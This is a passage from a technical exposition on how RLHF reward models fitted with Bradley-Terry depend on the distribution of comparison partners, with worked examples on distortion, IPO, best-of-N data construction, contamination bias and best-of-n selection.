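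This example depends on a near tie, but Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using a Pew Research Center survey. The survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated a reward for each option in three political groups and calculated the pairwise win rates these rewards imply. With a uniform partner distribution, the third option had the highest average win rate, although each group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the probability between partners put a different option first. The respondents never compared the options in pairs, so these results depend on the model used to generate the comparisons.

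### When responses face different partners

The average-win-rate rule fails when responses face different partners. Each response then has its own G, which depends on its partners' scores, so a higher win rate need not mean a higher score. If Bradley-Terry holds, the fit correctly adjusts for the strength of the partners. For example, a chess player who wins half their games against grandmasters should outrank one who wins 80% against beginners.

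Partner dependence can make the adjustment wrong. Suppose labellers compare response D only with a weak partner U, and D wins 80% of the time. They compare E only with a strong partner V, and E wins half the time. Comparisons between U and V are the only link between the two pairs. If V beats U 75% of the time, the fit scores D 0.29 above E. If V beats U 85% of the time, the fit scores E 0.35 above D. V's win rate may be that high only because its correct answer exposes an error in U. E would then outrank D because of an error in a response that labellers never compared with E.

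Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much harm this can do in the worst case. They give each labeller a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume each labeller follows Bradley-Terry, so the log-odds of preferring one response to another are β times the difference in utility. A training method's *distortion* is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations of labellers.

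RLHF's distortion is at least about β and at most of order β² when there is no limit on how far the policy can move and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution. If the policy must stay close to a reference policy that differs from the distribution that supplied the training pairs, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β.

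The exponential result comes from a case with three responses. Take β = 5 and these utilities:

| Response | 97% of labellers | 3% of labellers | Average utility | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | |

Labellers prefer a to b 71% of the time when they compare them directly. But suppose that c is about 150 times as common in the training pairs as either a or b. Nearly every comparison involving a or b is then with c, and b beats c slightly more often than a does, so the fit gives b a higher score than a. This would not matter if the trained policy could return c, which has the highest score. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, the trained policy is effectively limited to a and b, and it returns b, which has less than a sixth of a's average utility.

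These worst cases do not show how RLHF performs on ordinary data. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how large the distortion can be when the training pairs come from the reference policy. They find a much better guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Its distortion is at most about β/2 however the developer draws the pairs. If a labeller would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, the bound is 2.34.

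Gölz and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena's rankings may be highly sensitive to how it chooses pairs, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. Weighting pairs equally, as the Arena's 2024 paper does, partly addresses this because all models are then compared with the same partners, but the ranking still depends on which models are in the pool.

### An objective with an explicit partner distribution

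A developer can also write the partner distribution into the training objective. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, question the assumption that a separate reward for each response can stand in for preferences between pairs. They propose choosing the policy that maximises

average of Ψ(p(i,k)) − τ × KL(policy, reference policy),

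where i comes from the policy, k comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the solution, in which the probability of response i is proportional to

reference probability of i × exp(s(i) / τ), with s(i) = sum over k of μ(k) Ψ(p(i,k)).

So s(i) serves as the reward. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, s(i) is the average win rate, and the method is called identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO minimizes a squared error, and if both responses in each pair come from μ, the fitted gaps are exactly proportional to differences in average win rate. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same data gives the same order but different gaps.

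If Ψ converts probabilities to log-odds, the gap between i and j is

s(i) − s(j) = sum over k of μ(k) [m(i,k) − m(j,k)].

This is the average of the partner-specific effects, weighted only by how common each partner is. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that this version has the same optimum as DPO only if Bradley-Terry holds. Otherwise, DPO gives less weight to near-certain comparisons because of the slopes in its likelihood equations. In the earlier example, if the weak partner W and the strong partner S each supply half of the comparisons, the log-odds version favours A, while IPO and the Bradley-Terry fit favour B.

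Each choice of Ψ has a drawback. The log-odds version gives the same gaps for every μ if Bradley-Terry holds, but a few near-certain pairs can dominate the average. IPO limits the influence of any one partner, but its gaps depend on μ even if Bradley-Terry holds, because the difference between two responses' win probabilities varies with the partner they are compared against. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sampling highly ranked responses more often widens IPO's gaps and makes the trained policy less varied.

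### A defence of the standard fit

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if its reward step can rank a response below one that it usually beats. They answer that developers typically collect only one label per pair. They assume that exactly one labeller judges each possible pair of responses to a prompt, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. Under this assumption, a response that wins all of its comparisons gets the highest score. If the labels contain no cycles, they rank all the responses, and the scores reproduce that ranking.

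The average-win-rate rule explains why. Each response meets every other response once, so they all face the same partners, and the fit ranks them by number of wins. With n responses, one that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, and no other response can match it. (The winner's score is finite only if the developer penalises large scores.)

But this guarantee applies to the recorded labels, and one label per pair is a noisy record of what labellers prefer. In Xing's example, with one label per pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, B does so 35% of the time and C 5%, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases. The expected number of wins is 1.20 for A and 1.28 for B, so a reward model that averages over many similar prompts would probably still put B first. The assumption also excludes the many datasets with only one labelled pair per prompt.

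Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of the standard fit "largely incidental", because it comes from limits on the labelling budget. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with a single majority verdict before fitting. The scores then rank responses by how many others they usually beat, which is Copeland's voting rule, and A comes first. The method needs enough labels to establish the majority for every pair, and it discards the size of each majority.

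### Opposing candidates in survey experiments

Political scientists face the same choice of partner distribution in conjoint experiments on hypothetical candidates. They usually report the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) of an attribute. This is the change in the probability of choosing a candidate when that attribute changes, averaged over the candidate's other attributes and all of the opponent's attributes. The opponent is the comparison partner, so an AMCE is a difference between two average win rates.

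de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% drew every attribute from a uniform distribution. This produces many unrealistic candidates. In one study of how a candidate's gender affects votes, two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion. Of 296 actual Republican legislators, one was pro-choice and two were neutral.

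In that study, 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. De la Cuesta and colleagues recalculated the effect of being female using profiles that matched the members of the 115th US Congress. The table gives the results for congressional candidates in percentage points.

| Distribution of profiles | Effect of being female | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
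| Republican legislators | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Democratic legislators | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

The original study concluded that gender made little difference in congressional races. With realistic profiles, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. The last two rows come from experiments simulated with a model of the original answers, because nobody had run the study with realistic profiles. When de la Cuesta and colleagues instead reweighted the original answers, the estimated effects were in the same direction but less precise.

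The estimate changes only if the effect of gender varies with the other attributes and the new distribution gives those attributes different probabilities. For presidential candidates, the uniform and realistic distributions also differed greatly, but the effect of being female stayed close to its uniform value of −2.42 points because gender interacted little with the other attributes. Similarly, a change in the distribution of partners changes the fitted rewards only if the labels depend on the partner.

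The profile distribution covers both candidates, so these figures do not isolate the opponent's influence. In the model behind them, the effect of a candidate's gender can vary with the opponent's gender but not with the opponent's other attributes. The change was the sum of small contributions from many attributes, so most of it probably came from the candidate's own profile.

### Best-of-N pair construction

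*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* derives the scores a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when a developer pairs the best of N candidates from a base distribution with a rejected response. The analysis assumes that a single latent reward determines which candidate is best, so a judge's preference between two responses never depends on the other candidates in the pool.

The simplest case is one in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from the base distribution. The winner and loser then come independently from two distributions, so by Pukdee and colleagues' earlier result, Bradley-Terry holds exactly and the score is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Let F be a response's quantile, the fraction of base samples that are no better than it. All N candidates fall at or below that quantile with probability F^N. If the responses are so varied that no single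 one has much probability, differentiating F^N shows that a response is N × F^(N−1) times as common among winners as in the base distribution. Its score is therefore

(N − 1) log F + a constant.

For responses at quantiles 0.5 and 0.9, the gap is 1.76 with N = 4 and 8.8 with N = 16. Suppose the developer switches to a stronger base model, and the same two responses are now at quantiles 0.2 and 0.3. With N = 4, the gap falls from 1.76 to 1.22, even though the judge hasn't changed.

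The gap between two responses' scores depends on N and on how many base samples fall between them, but not on how much better one response is than the other. Raising N from 4 to 16 multiplies every gap by five, which in reinforcement learning has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by five.

The developer could also draw a separate set of N candidates and use the worst of them as the rejected response. The score is then (N − 1) log(F / (1 − F)) plus a constant. The next table compares the gaps for N = 4.

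| Quantiles of the two responses | Gap if the rejected response is a random draw | Gap if it is the worst of a separate four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 1.76 | 6.59 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.62 |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.03 | 2.11 |

With random draws as partners, two excellent responses get nearly the same score. With the worst of four draws as the partner, their scores are far apart, because a response at the 99th percentile is the worst of four only an eighth as often as one at the 98th. But either response is the worst of four so rarely that a developer would need an enormous dataset to learn the difference.

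Both formulas rise with F, so the scores always preserve the latent ranking. This assumes a single latent reward. The theorem would not apply if the judge's verdict on two responses could change with the partner.

Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates as the chosen one, picking either the worst or a random one of the rest. The chosen response is then better than the rejected one in every pair, so every win probability is 0 or 1, and no finite scores can reproduce them. If the developer limits the size of the scores, the result also depends on how often each pair appears. As N grows, the fitted gaps approach those of the corresponding independent version. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / (N − 1) with a random rejected response, and exponentially with the worst one.

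With N = 2, this is ordinary pairwise labelling. All responses face the same partner distribution, and a response's average win rate is its quantile. With a larger N, responses face different partner distributions. If N = 4 and the rejected response is a random one of the remaining three, a median response is rejected in 70% of its pairs, and in half of the pairs where it is rejected, its partner is above about the 83rd percentile. A developer whose judge shows partner dependence therefore can't rely on the average-win-rate rule for data with N above 2.

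A larger N makes each label more informative, because the gaps between target scores grow and small errors are less likely to reverse the order. But it also concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs. With a finite set of responses and partners drawn independently at random, the comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best response as N grows. A star has no loops, so any two of the other responses are linked only through the best one. If labels depended on the partner, the fitted gap between those two responses would be their partner-specific effect with the best response as the partner.

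The experiments in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* show this trade-off. On synthetic data, a larger N gave more accurate reward models when there were few pairs. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Using N = 16 therefore required a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. A small N never overtook a large one on these data, possibly because the test pairs did not cover the whole range of responses.

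The researchers also kept N at 4 and reshaped the base distribution by making responses in a chosen band of quality more or less common. The theory predicts that accuracy improves when more base samples fall between the responses the test compares.

| Test data | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses, or fewer low-scoring ones |
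| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Fewer middling responses | More high-scoring responses |
| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | Fewer middling to high-scoring responses | More middling to high-scoring responses |

The safety result fits the prediction best, because the test is to tell harmful responses from acceptable ones. The strength of the base model may explain the mathematics result, which seems to conflict with the expectation that plausible but wrong solutions are the useful partners. The model's typical response scored about as high as the correct solutions in the test set, so removing some of these responses left a larger share of the samples between the wrong and the correct solutions. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on knowing where the test pairs lie, and a developer would need that information before choosing how to reshape the pool.

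In the UltraFeedback experiments on N, the labels came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, so they could not depend on the partner. The choice of partners still changed how accurately the fitted model ranked the test pairs.

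## Reward models that see each response only once

The equations so far give each response its own score, fitted to many labels, but a typical response in a preference dataset appears in only one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast this with Chatbot Arena in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 for each model. A preference dataset with N responses typically has only N/2 comparisons, but recovering N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

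Fitting a separate score to each response does not work when each response appears in only one comparison, because the comparison graph splits into isolated pairs and the fit has no finite solution. A reward model avoids this by computing scores from features of the response, so similar responses get similar scores.

Suppose labellers compare response A with a weak partner and a nearly identical response A' with a strong one. The model gives A and A' almost the same score, and that score has to fit both labels. The fit therefore still averages over partners, but across all responses the model represents as similar. In the simplest case, the features only show which of a few groups a response belongs to. The earlier results then apply with groups in place of responses, and p(i,j) is the rate at which group i beats group j.

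### A reward that is linear in features

Let f(i) now be the list of response i's features, and let the reward be r(i) = θ·f(i), the sum of the features multiplied by their coefficients θ. Sun and colleagues trace this version of Bradley-Terry to 1973. Write Δ(i,j) for the feature difference f(i) − f(j). The fitted gap is θ·Δ(i,j), so the fit is a logistic regression on feature differences. Its likelihood equations are

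sum over pairs of q(i,j) [p(i,j) − σ(θ·Δ(i,j))] Δ(i,j) = 0,

with one equation for each feature. The fit no longer has to reproduce any response's win rate. It only has to reproduce, for each feature, the average amount by which winners exceed losers.

As before, the slope w(i,j) turns errors in probability into errors in log-odds. Solving for θ gives

θ = [sum of q w Δ Δᵀ]⁻¹ × [sum of q w Δ m],

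where Δ Δᵀ is the table of products of a pair's feature differences. (If each response has its own indicator feature, the matrix in the first bracket is the weighted Laplacian.) With only one feature, the formula becomes

θ = sum of q w Δ² (m/Δ) / sum of q w Δ².

The ratio m/Δ is the coefficient that would fit the pair exactly, so the fitted coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios. A pair's weight grows with its slope and with the square of its feature difference. This weighting is sensible if Bradley-Terry holds with a linear reward, because two responses that differ greatly in a feature give a much more precise estimate of its coefficient than two that barely differ.

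Suppose that the feature measures how detailed a response is. Half the pairs have weak partners. They differ by 2 in detail, and their true coefficient is +1, so labellers prefer the more detailed response. The other half have strong partners. They differ by only 0.5, and their coefficient is −1, because labellers regard the extra detail as padding. If the slopes were equal, the weights would be proportional to 4 and 0.25, and the fitted coefficient would be

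(4 × 1 − 0.25 × 1) / 4.25 = 0.88.

The strong pairs would have 6% of the weight. In the actual logistic fit, the coefficient solves

2 × [0.881 − σ(2θ)] + 0.5 × [0.378 − σ(0.5θ)] = 0,

which gives θ = 0.78.

| Partners | Share of pairs | Feature difference | True coefficient | True probability | Fitted probability | Slope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 2 | +1 | 0.881 | 0.826 | 0.124 | 89% |
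| Strong | 50% | 0.5 | −1 | 0.378 | 0.596 | 0.246 | 11% |

The probabilities are those of preferring the more detailed response. Close contests have steeper slopes than lopsided ones, which doubles the relative weight of the strong pairs, but their smaller squared differences divide it by sixteen. Close comparisons among strong responses therefore count for little even when they are half of the data. The fit gets the order wrong in all of them, and the coefficient would not turn negative until they made up about 93% of the pairs.

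As in the tabular case, more labels with the same mix of partners would not help. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, proves that the estimates converge to a "least false" value, again the KL projection, and that this value depends on the distribution of the covariates. In a reward fit, the covariates are feature differences, so changing the partners changes their distribution even if the responses under study stay the same.

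### Effects that leak between features

With several features, each coefficient can also absorb effects that belong to another feature. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, describe this problem for experiments with more than one treatment. Their illustration is based on Project STAR, which randomly assigned pupils within each school to a small class, a class with a teaching aide or a regular class. Suppose that two equally large schools assign pupils as follows:

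| School | Small class | Teaching aide | Regular class | True effect of small class | True effect of aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

A regression of test scores on the two treatments and the school estimates the effect of small classes as −0.47, although they have no effect on anyone. The regression fits the same aide effect in every school, so part of the aide's benefit in the second school is counted in that school's baseline. The baseline is then too high for pupils in that school's small classes, which makes the small-class coefficient negative.

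Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues prove that each treatment's coefficient is the sum of two parts. The first is a weighted average of that treatment's own effects, with weights that average to one. The second is a combination of the other treatments' effects, with weights that average to zero. This second part is zero if the other treatments' effects are the same in every school, but generally not if they vary.

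The same thing can happen in a reward fit when a feature's effect varies with the partner. Suppose that headings never influence labellers, while greater length adds 2 to the log-odds against weak partners and nothing against strong ones. Three kinds of comparison are equally common:

| Partner | Difference in headings | Difference in length | True log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
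| Weak | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.09 |
| Strong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Strong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |

The logistic fit gives headings and length the same coefficient, 0.54. It predicts that headings alone would win 63% of comparisons, but they win half. Correlation between the features is not enough to cause this error, because if length added 2 against every partner, the fit would recover the true coefficients, 0 for headings and 2 for length.

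With equal slopes, the coefficient on headings is

⅓ (effect of headings, weak) + ⅔ (effect of headings, strong) + ⅓ (effect of length, weak) − ⅓ (effect of length, strong),

or 0.67. The weights on headings' own effects sum to one and those on length's effects sum to zero, as in the theorem. This carries over exactly to logistic fits once the slopes are included, because the matrix weights always sum to the identity matrix.

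Two other properties of linear regression do not carry over to a reward fit. In a linear regression, the weights depend only on how the treatments were assigned, but in a logistic fit they also depend on the labels, through the slopes. The theorem also guarantees that a treatment's own weights are never negative if the controls capture how assignment varies, but a reward fit has no such guarantee. A pair can count negatively towards a feature's own coefficient if one response has more of that feature, but by a smaller margin than the differences in the remaining features would predict.

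Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed nine studies and found significant contamination in two of the three observational studies but in none of the six experiments. In Project STAR, the effects varied, but assignment rates differed too little between schools to cause significant contamination. Preference data are probably closer to the observational case. Even if a developer pairs responses at random, length, headings and correctness still vary together according to how the models write, and this pattern may differ between weak and strong partners.

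### Connectivity between training and test pairs

Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure called *connectivity* for judging in advance whether the training pairs contain enough information about the test pairs, which are the ones that matter later. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, we can calculate their average squared disagreement about score gaps on the training pairs and divide it by the same quantity on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is close to zero, two reward functions can give almost the same score gaps on the training pairs and still disagree about the test pairs.

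When each response has its own score and the test distribution is uniform, connectivity is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, which is zero if the graph is disconnected. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average squared feature differences in training, after rescaling by the corresponding matrix for the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the squared error in score gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

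A synthetic experiment varied the quality of the rejected responses while keeping the true scores fixed. Connectivity was 3.3 when the rejected responses were drawn uniformly and peaked at about 4.0 with a slight tilt towards worse ones. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all the rejected responses were very poor and to 0.006 when nearly all were very good. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the true score gaps were already large.

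They also tested the measure on four real datasets. For each one, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs, using frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured its accuracy on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The margin in the table is the size of the learned score gaps.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
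| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP beats the first two datasets despite its smaller margin, which suggests that connectivity matters. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, so they may contain little information about the distinctions that general instructions require. But there are only four datasets, and they also differ in prompts, labellers and sources of responses. Oddly, SHP is better connected to UltraFeedback's test pairs than UltraFeedback's own training pairs are. Connectivity should equal 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's value is below 0.001. The measure depends on the worst of thousands of directions in feature space, and 10,000 pairs are probably too few to estimate that accurately.

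The experiment provides no evidence about partner dependence. A reward model that scores each response separately supplied the test labels, so they could not depend on the partner. Connectivity does not use labels. In the example with one feature, training only on weak partners and testing only on strong ones would give a connectivity of 2² / 0.5² = 16, which is excellent. But the fitted coefficient would be +1, and the right one for the test pairs is −1. High connectivity means the training pairs determine the scores precisely, not that labellers would judge the test pairs the same way.

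### What a neural network changes

A neural network can remove some of the error in the example because it learns its own features and its reward need not be linear in any of them. Suppose the weak partners have a detail level of 0, the strong partners 1.5, and the response under study 2. Scores of 0, 2.5 and 2, respectively, then reproduce all the labels. The coefficient seemed to depend on the partner only because the linear model could not represent a reward that rises and then falls as detail increases.

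But those scores also predict that the strong partner beats the weak one with log-odds of 2.5, or 92% of the time. If the true figure is 82%, the labels do depend on the partner, and no network can fit them, because its input is only the prompt and one response. If the three kinds of comparison are equally common, the best fit any network can reach puts the response 0.29 below its strong partner, while the direct comparison gives 0.5. This is much better than the linear fit, which gets the order wrong. But a network of any size would fail on the earlier example with partners W and S, in which the order of A and B depended on the mix of partners.

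Extra capacity also has a drawback. Pukdee and colleagues note that connectivity can only fall as the model becomes more flexible, because more reward functions might then agree on the training pairs but disagree elsewhere. Where the training data have few close comparisons among strong responses, the network has to extrapolate from other pairs.

The size of the feature difference still matters during training. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the size of the gradient for the network's final scoring layer is the prediction error times the distance between the two responses' internal representations, and they derive an upper bound of the same form for the layers below. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, the gradients they measured grew with distance. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together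 and produced the smallest gradients. One such pair is a correct program and a near copy with a logical error.

Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average. It improved reward models built on two small language models, with gains of more than 5% on reasoning pairs. The reweighting affects only how efficiently the model learns if Bradley-Terry holds and the network can represent the true reward, but it also changes what the fit estimates if labels depend on the partner. In the one-feature example, dividing by distance raises the strong pairs' weight from 11% to 28% and lowers the coefficient from 0.78 to 0.43, still positive.

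Training only on excellent responses may not solve the problem either. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models trained on pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model to be improved, with ones trained on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. After reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate was 26.8% with the Qwen pairs, 22.4% with the Gemini pairs and 30.7% with both. Adding the Gemini pairs did not help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, so the reward model may have learned superficial features from them that the judge prefers. The experiment changed the responses and their partners together, so the results could have arisen without partner dependence.

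### Dropping the partner and crossing prompts

Sun and colleagues prove that the error of a neural Bradley-Terry fit shrinks as the number of pairs grows, if a smooth true reward generated the labels. They recommend comparing responses that are close in reward, because small errors in a probability near 0 or 1 become large errors in log-odds. Under the linear formula, the two responses should also be far apart in features. Strong samples from one policy are often close in both reward and features, which limits what comparing them can contribute.

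Sun and colleagues also test a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won, without any information about its partner, and uses the log-odds of winning as the reward. With enough data, the classifier estimates the average win rate against the partners that similar responses happened to face, without adjusting for how strong those partners were. In experiments with six language models, the classifiers generally selected better responses from 500 samples than the Bradley-Terry models did, but the Bradley-Terry models were better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

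In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts. With 40,000 labels, reward models trained on these pairs outperformed those trained on same-prompt pairs. To find out why, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and built two more datasets. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairing across prompts helped greatly. When they paired the best response with the worst, pairing across prompts made less difference. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were about as similar in score as the two middle-ranked ones, so the problem is probably common in practice.

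This is consistent with the weights in the linear case, since responses to different prompts usually differ more in their features. But an existing reward model supplied the labels, with more errors when two scores were close, so each response's true reward didn't depend on its partner. People might use different standards to compare a good answer to an easy question with a mediocre answer to a hard one than to compare two answers to the same question. If so, adding cross-prompt pairs would shift most of the weight to comparisons unlike those that matter when a developer chooses among several answers to one prompt.

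## Best-of-n selection when deployment partners differ from training partners

Best-of-n selection returns the candidate with the highest fitted score. If all responses faced the same partners in training, this is the candidate with the highest average win rate against those partners, but the right candidate to return depends on which responses the developer wants it to beat.

### Three possible targets

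The developer may want the returned response to beat the other candidates in the batch. The candidates all come from one policy, so we can describe each by its quantile, the fraction of the policy's responses that score lower. The quantiles of n random draws divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average. The best candidate therefore has an average quantile of n/(n + 1), and the second best has an average quantile of (n − 1)/(n + 1).

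| n | Average quantile of the best | Average quantile of the second best | Random pairs with both responses above the second-best quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.4% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.1% |

Best-of-n selection usually comes down to a choice between the top few candidates, where each one's closest rival is a strong response. If the developer trained on random pairs from the same policy, the training data contain few such comparisons. The partners hardly change, however, if the developer only wants to beat a typical candidate. With n = 16, the 15 losing candidates have an average quantile of 0.47, so a typical one is much like a random sample from the policy.

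The developer may instead want to beat a fixed baseline, such as a competitor's model or the reference model on a leaderboard. The comparison partners are then the baseline's responses. Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline on AlpacaEval changed how models ranked.

Most users see one response and have nothing to compare it with. Scores fitted to pairs have no fixed zero, so the best of 16 unacceptable responses can score the same as the best of 16 good ones. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) add an outside option to the preference data so that the reward model also learns whether a response is good enough. The outside option works like an extra partner that every response is compared with. Their method draws candidates in small batches and stops when it finds an acceptable one. It reduced reliability failures by 70% when they tuned it for safety, and made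 generation over 22% faster on a film-review task when they tuned it for speed.

A user who sees only one response may also be satisfied with a wrong answer because they have no other response to reveal the mistake. A developer who cares about correctness might therefore still prefer labels from labellers who saw the response next to a strong partner.

### How far a change of partners can move the win rates

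Suppose that responses i and j both face partners from a distribution μ in training and from a distribution ν in deployment. Let D(k) = p(i,k) − p(j,k) be i's lead in win probability when the partner is k. The average lead is the sum of μ(k) D(k) in training and the sum of ν(k) D(k) in deployment, so the change is

sum over k of [ν(k) − μ(k)] D(k).

The *total variation distance* T between μ and ν is half the sum of |ν(k) − μ(k)|. It is the amount of probability that has to move between partners to turn μ into ν. Moving probability from one partner to another changes the average lead by that amount times the difference between two values of D. This difference can't exceed the largest D minus the smallest, so

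|change in average lead| ≤ T × (largest D − smallest D).

If i's lead in training is greater than this bound, i also leads in deployment.

In the earlier example, A leads B by 0.10 with the weak partner W and trails by 0.15 with the strong partner S, so D has a range of 0.25. With 80% weak partners in training, A's average lead is 0.05. If all the deployment partners are strong, T is 0.8 and the bound is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The lead falls by exactly this amount, to −0.15. The reward model picks A, which beats S 30% of the time, although B would have won 45% of the time. The bound implies that A keeps its lead as long as T is below 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, which means more than 60% weak partners, the same threshold as before.

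The mistake does no harm if S is one of the candidates, because the fit scores S above both A and B. It matters if S is an opponent's answer that the developer's own policy can't produce. Suppose the policy produces A and B equally often and the opponent always answers with S. The next table shows what happens as n grows.

| n | Chance of returning A | Average fitted score | Win rate against training partners | Win rate against S |
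|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.74 | 75.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.83 | 76.8% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 94% | 1.89 | 77.7% | 30.9% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 1.91 | 78.0% | 30.0% |

As n grows, the developer becomes more likely to return A. The fitted score and the win rate against the training partners both rise, while the win rate against the actual opponent falls.

Xing's example of three proofs shows the same conflict within a batch. If the policy produces all three equally often, B has the highest average win rate. A batch of 16 almost always contains both A and B, and the fitted reward ranks B highest. B is the right choice for beating a random sample from the policy, but labellers usually prefer A, its closest rival in the batch, when they see the two together.

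The bound is hard to use on real text. Two models almost never write the same response, so T between their outputs is close to 1. A developer can get a smaller T by grouping partners into classes, if D is the same for all partners in a class. For example, if D depended only on the partner's quantile, T between a random sample and the second-best candidate would be 0.27 for n = 4, 0.69 for n = 16 and 0.89 for n = 64. The range of D is a bigger obstacle, because estimating it requires labels from comparisons against strong partners.

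### When the change does no harm

Changing the partners does not change the order of i and j if D(k) has the same sign for every k. This condition always holds under the Bradley-Terry model, and strong stochastic transitivity is enough to prevent a reversal.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n, for any policy and any n. The result assumes that one order is correct against every opponent, which is not true for A and B.

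*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) relaxes the requirement that the reward model be perfectly accurate. Sriraman and Block measure the model's error by how often it and the true reward disagree about which of two random responses from the sampling policy is better. They judge the response that best-of-n returns by its win rate against that policy, and prove that best-of-n is optimal if the error is small and the developer chooses n well. The result extends to a different opponent, such as GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, if the opponent's distribution of responses is close enough to the policy's.

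Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical true reward means much when comparisons are the only data, and they use only the order it implies. But their win rate assumes one true order, so the better response in any pair always wins. Their theorems therefore cover errors in the reward model, but not changes in labellers' preferences.

### Estimating the win rate against a named opponent

A developer can also measure the target directly. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, define it as

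W_N(ρ) = average of p(i,k), where i is the best-of-N response and k comes from a reference policy ρ.

The average is over prompts as well as partners, and ρ specifies which partners to include. The definition does not assume a Bradley-Terry model, because it uses the probability that labellers prefer one response to another rather than a difference between scores.

To estimate W_N(ρ), the developer needs a log of labelled pairs in which the first response came from the sampling policy and the second came independently from ρ. Let F be the first response's reward quantile. As in best-of-N pair construction, best-of-N returns this response about N × F^(N−1) times as often as a single draw would, so weighting the logged labels by this factor estimates the win rate of best-of-N. With N = 16, the weight is close to 16 for a response at the very top, 6.3 at a quantile of 0.94 and almost zero at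 the median. The developer can estimate F by drawing and scoring more samples, without knowing the probability that the model assigns to any response.

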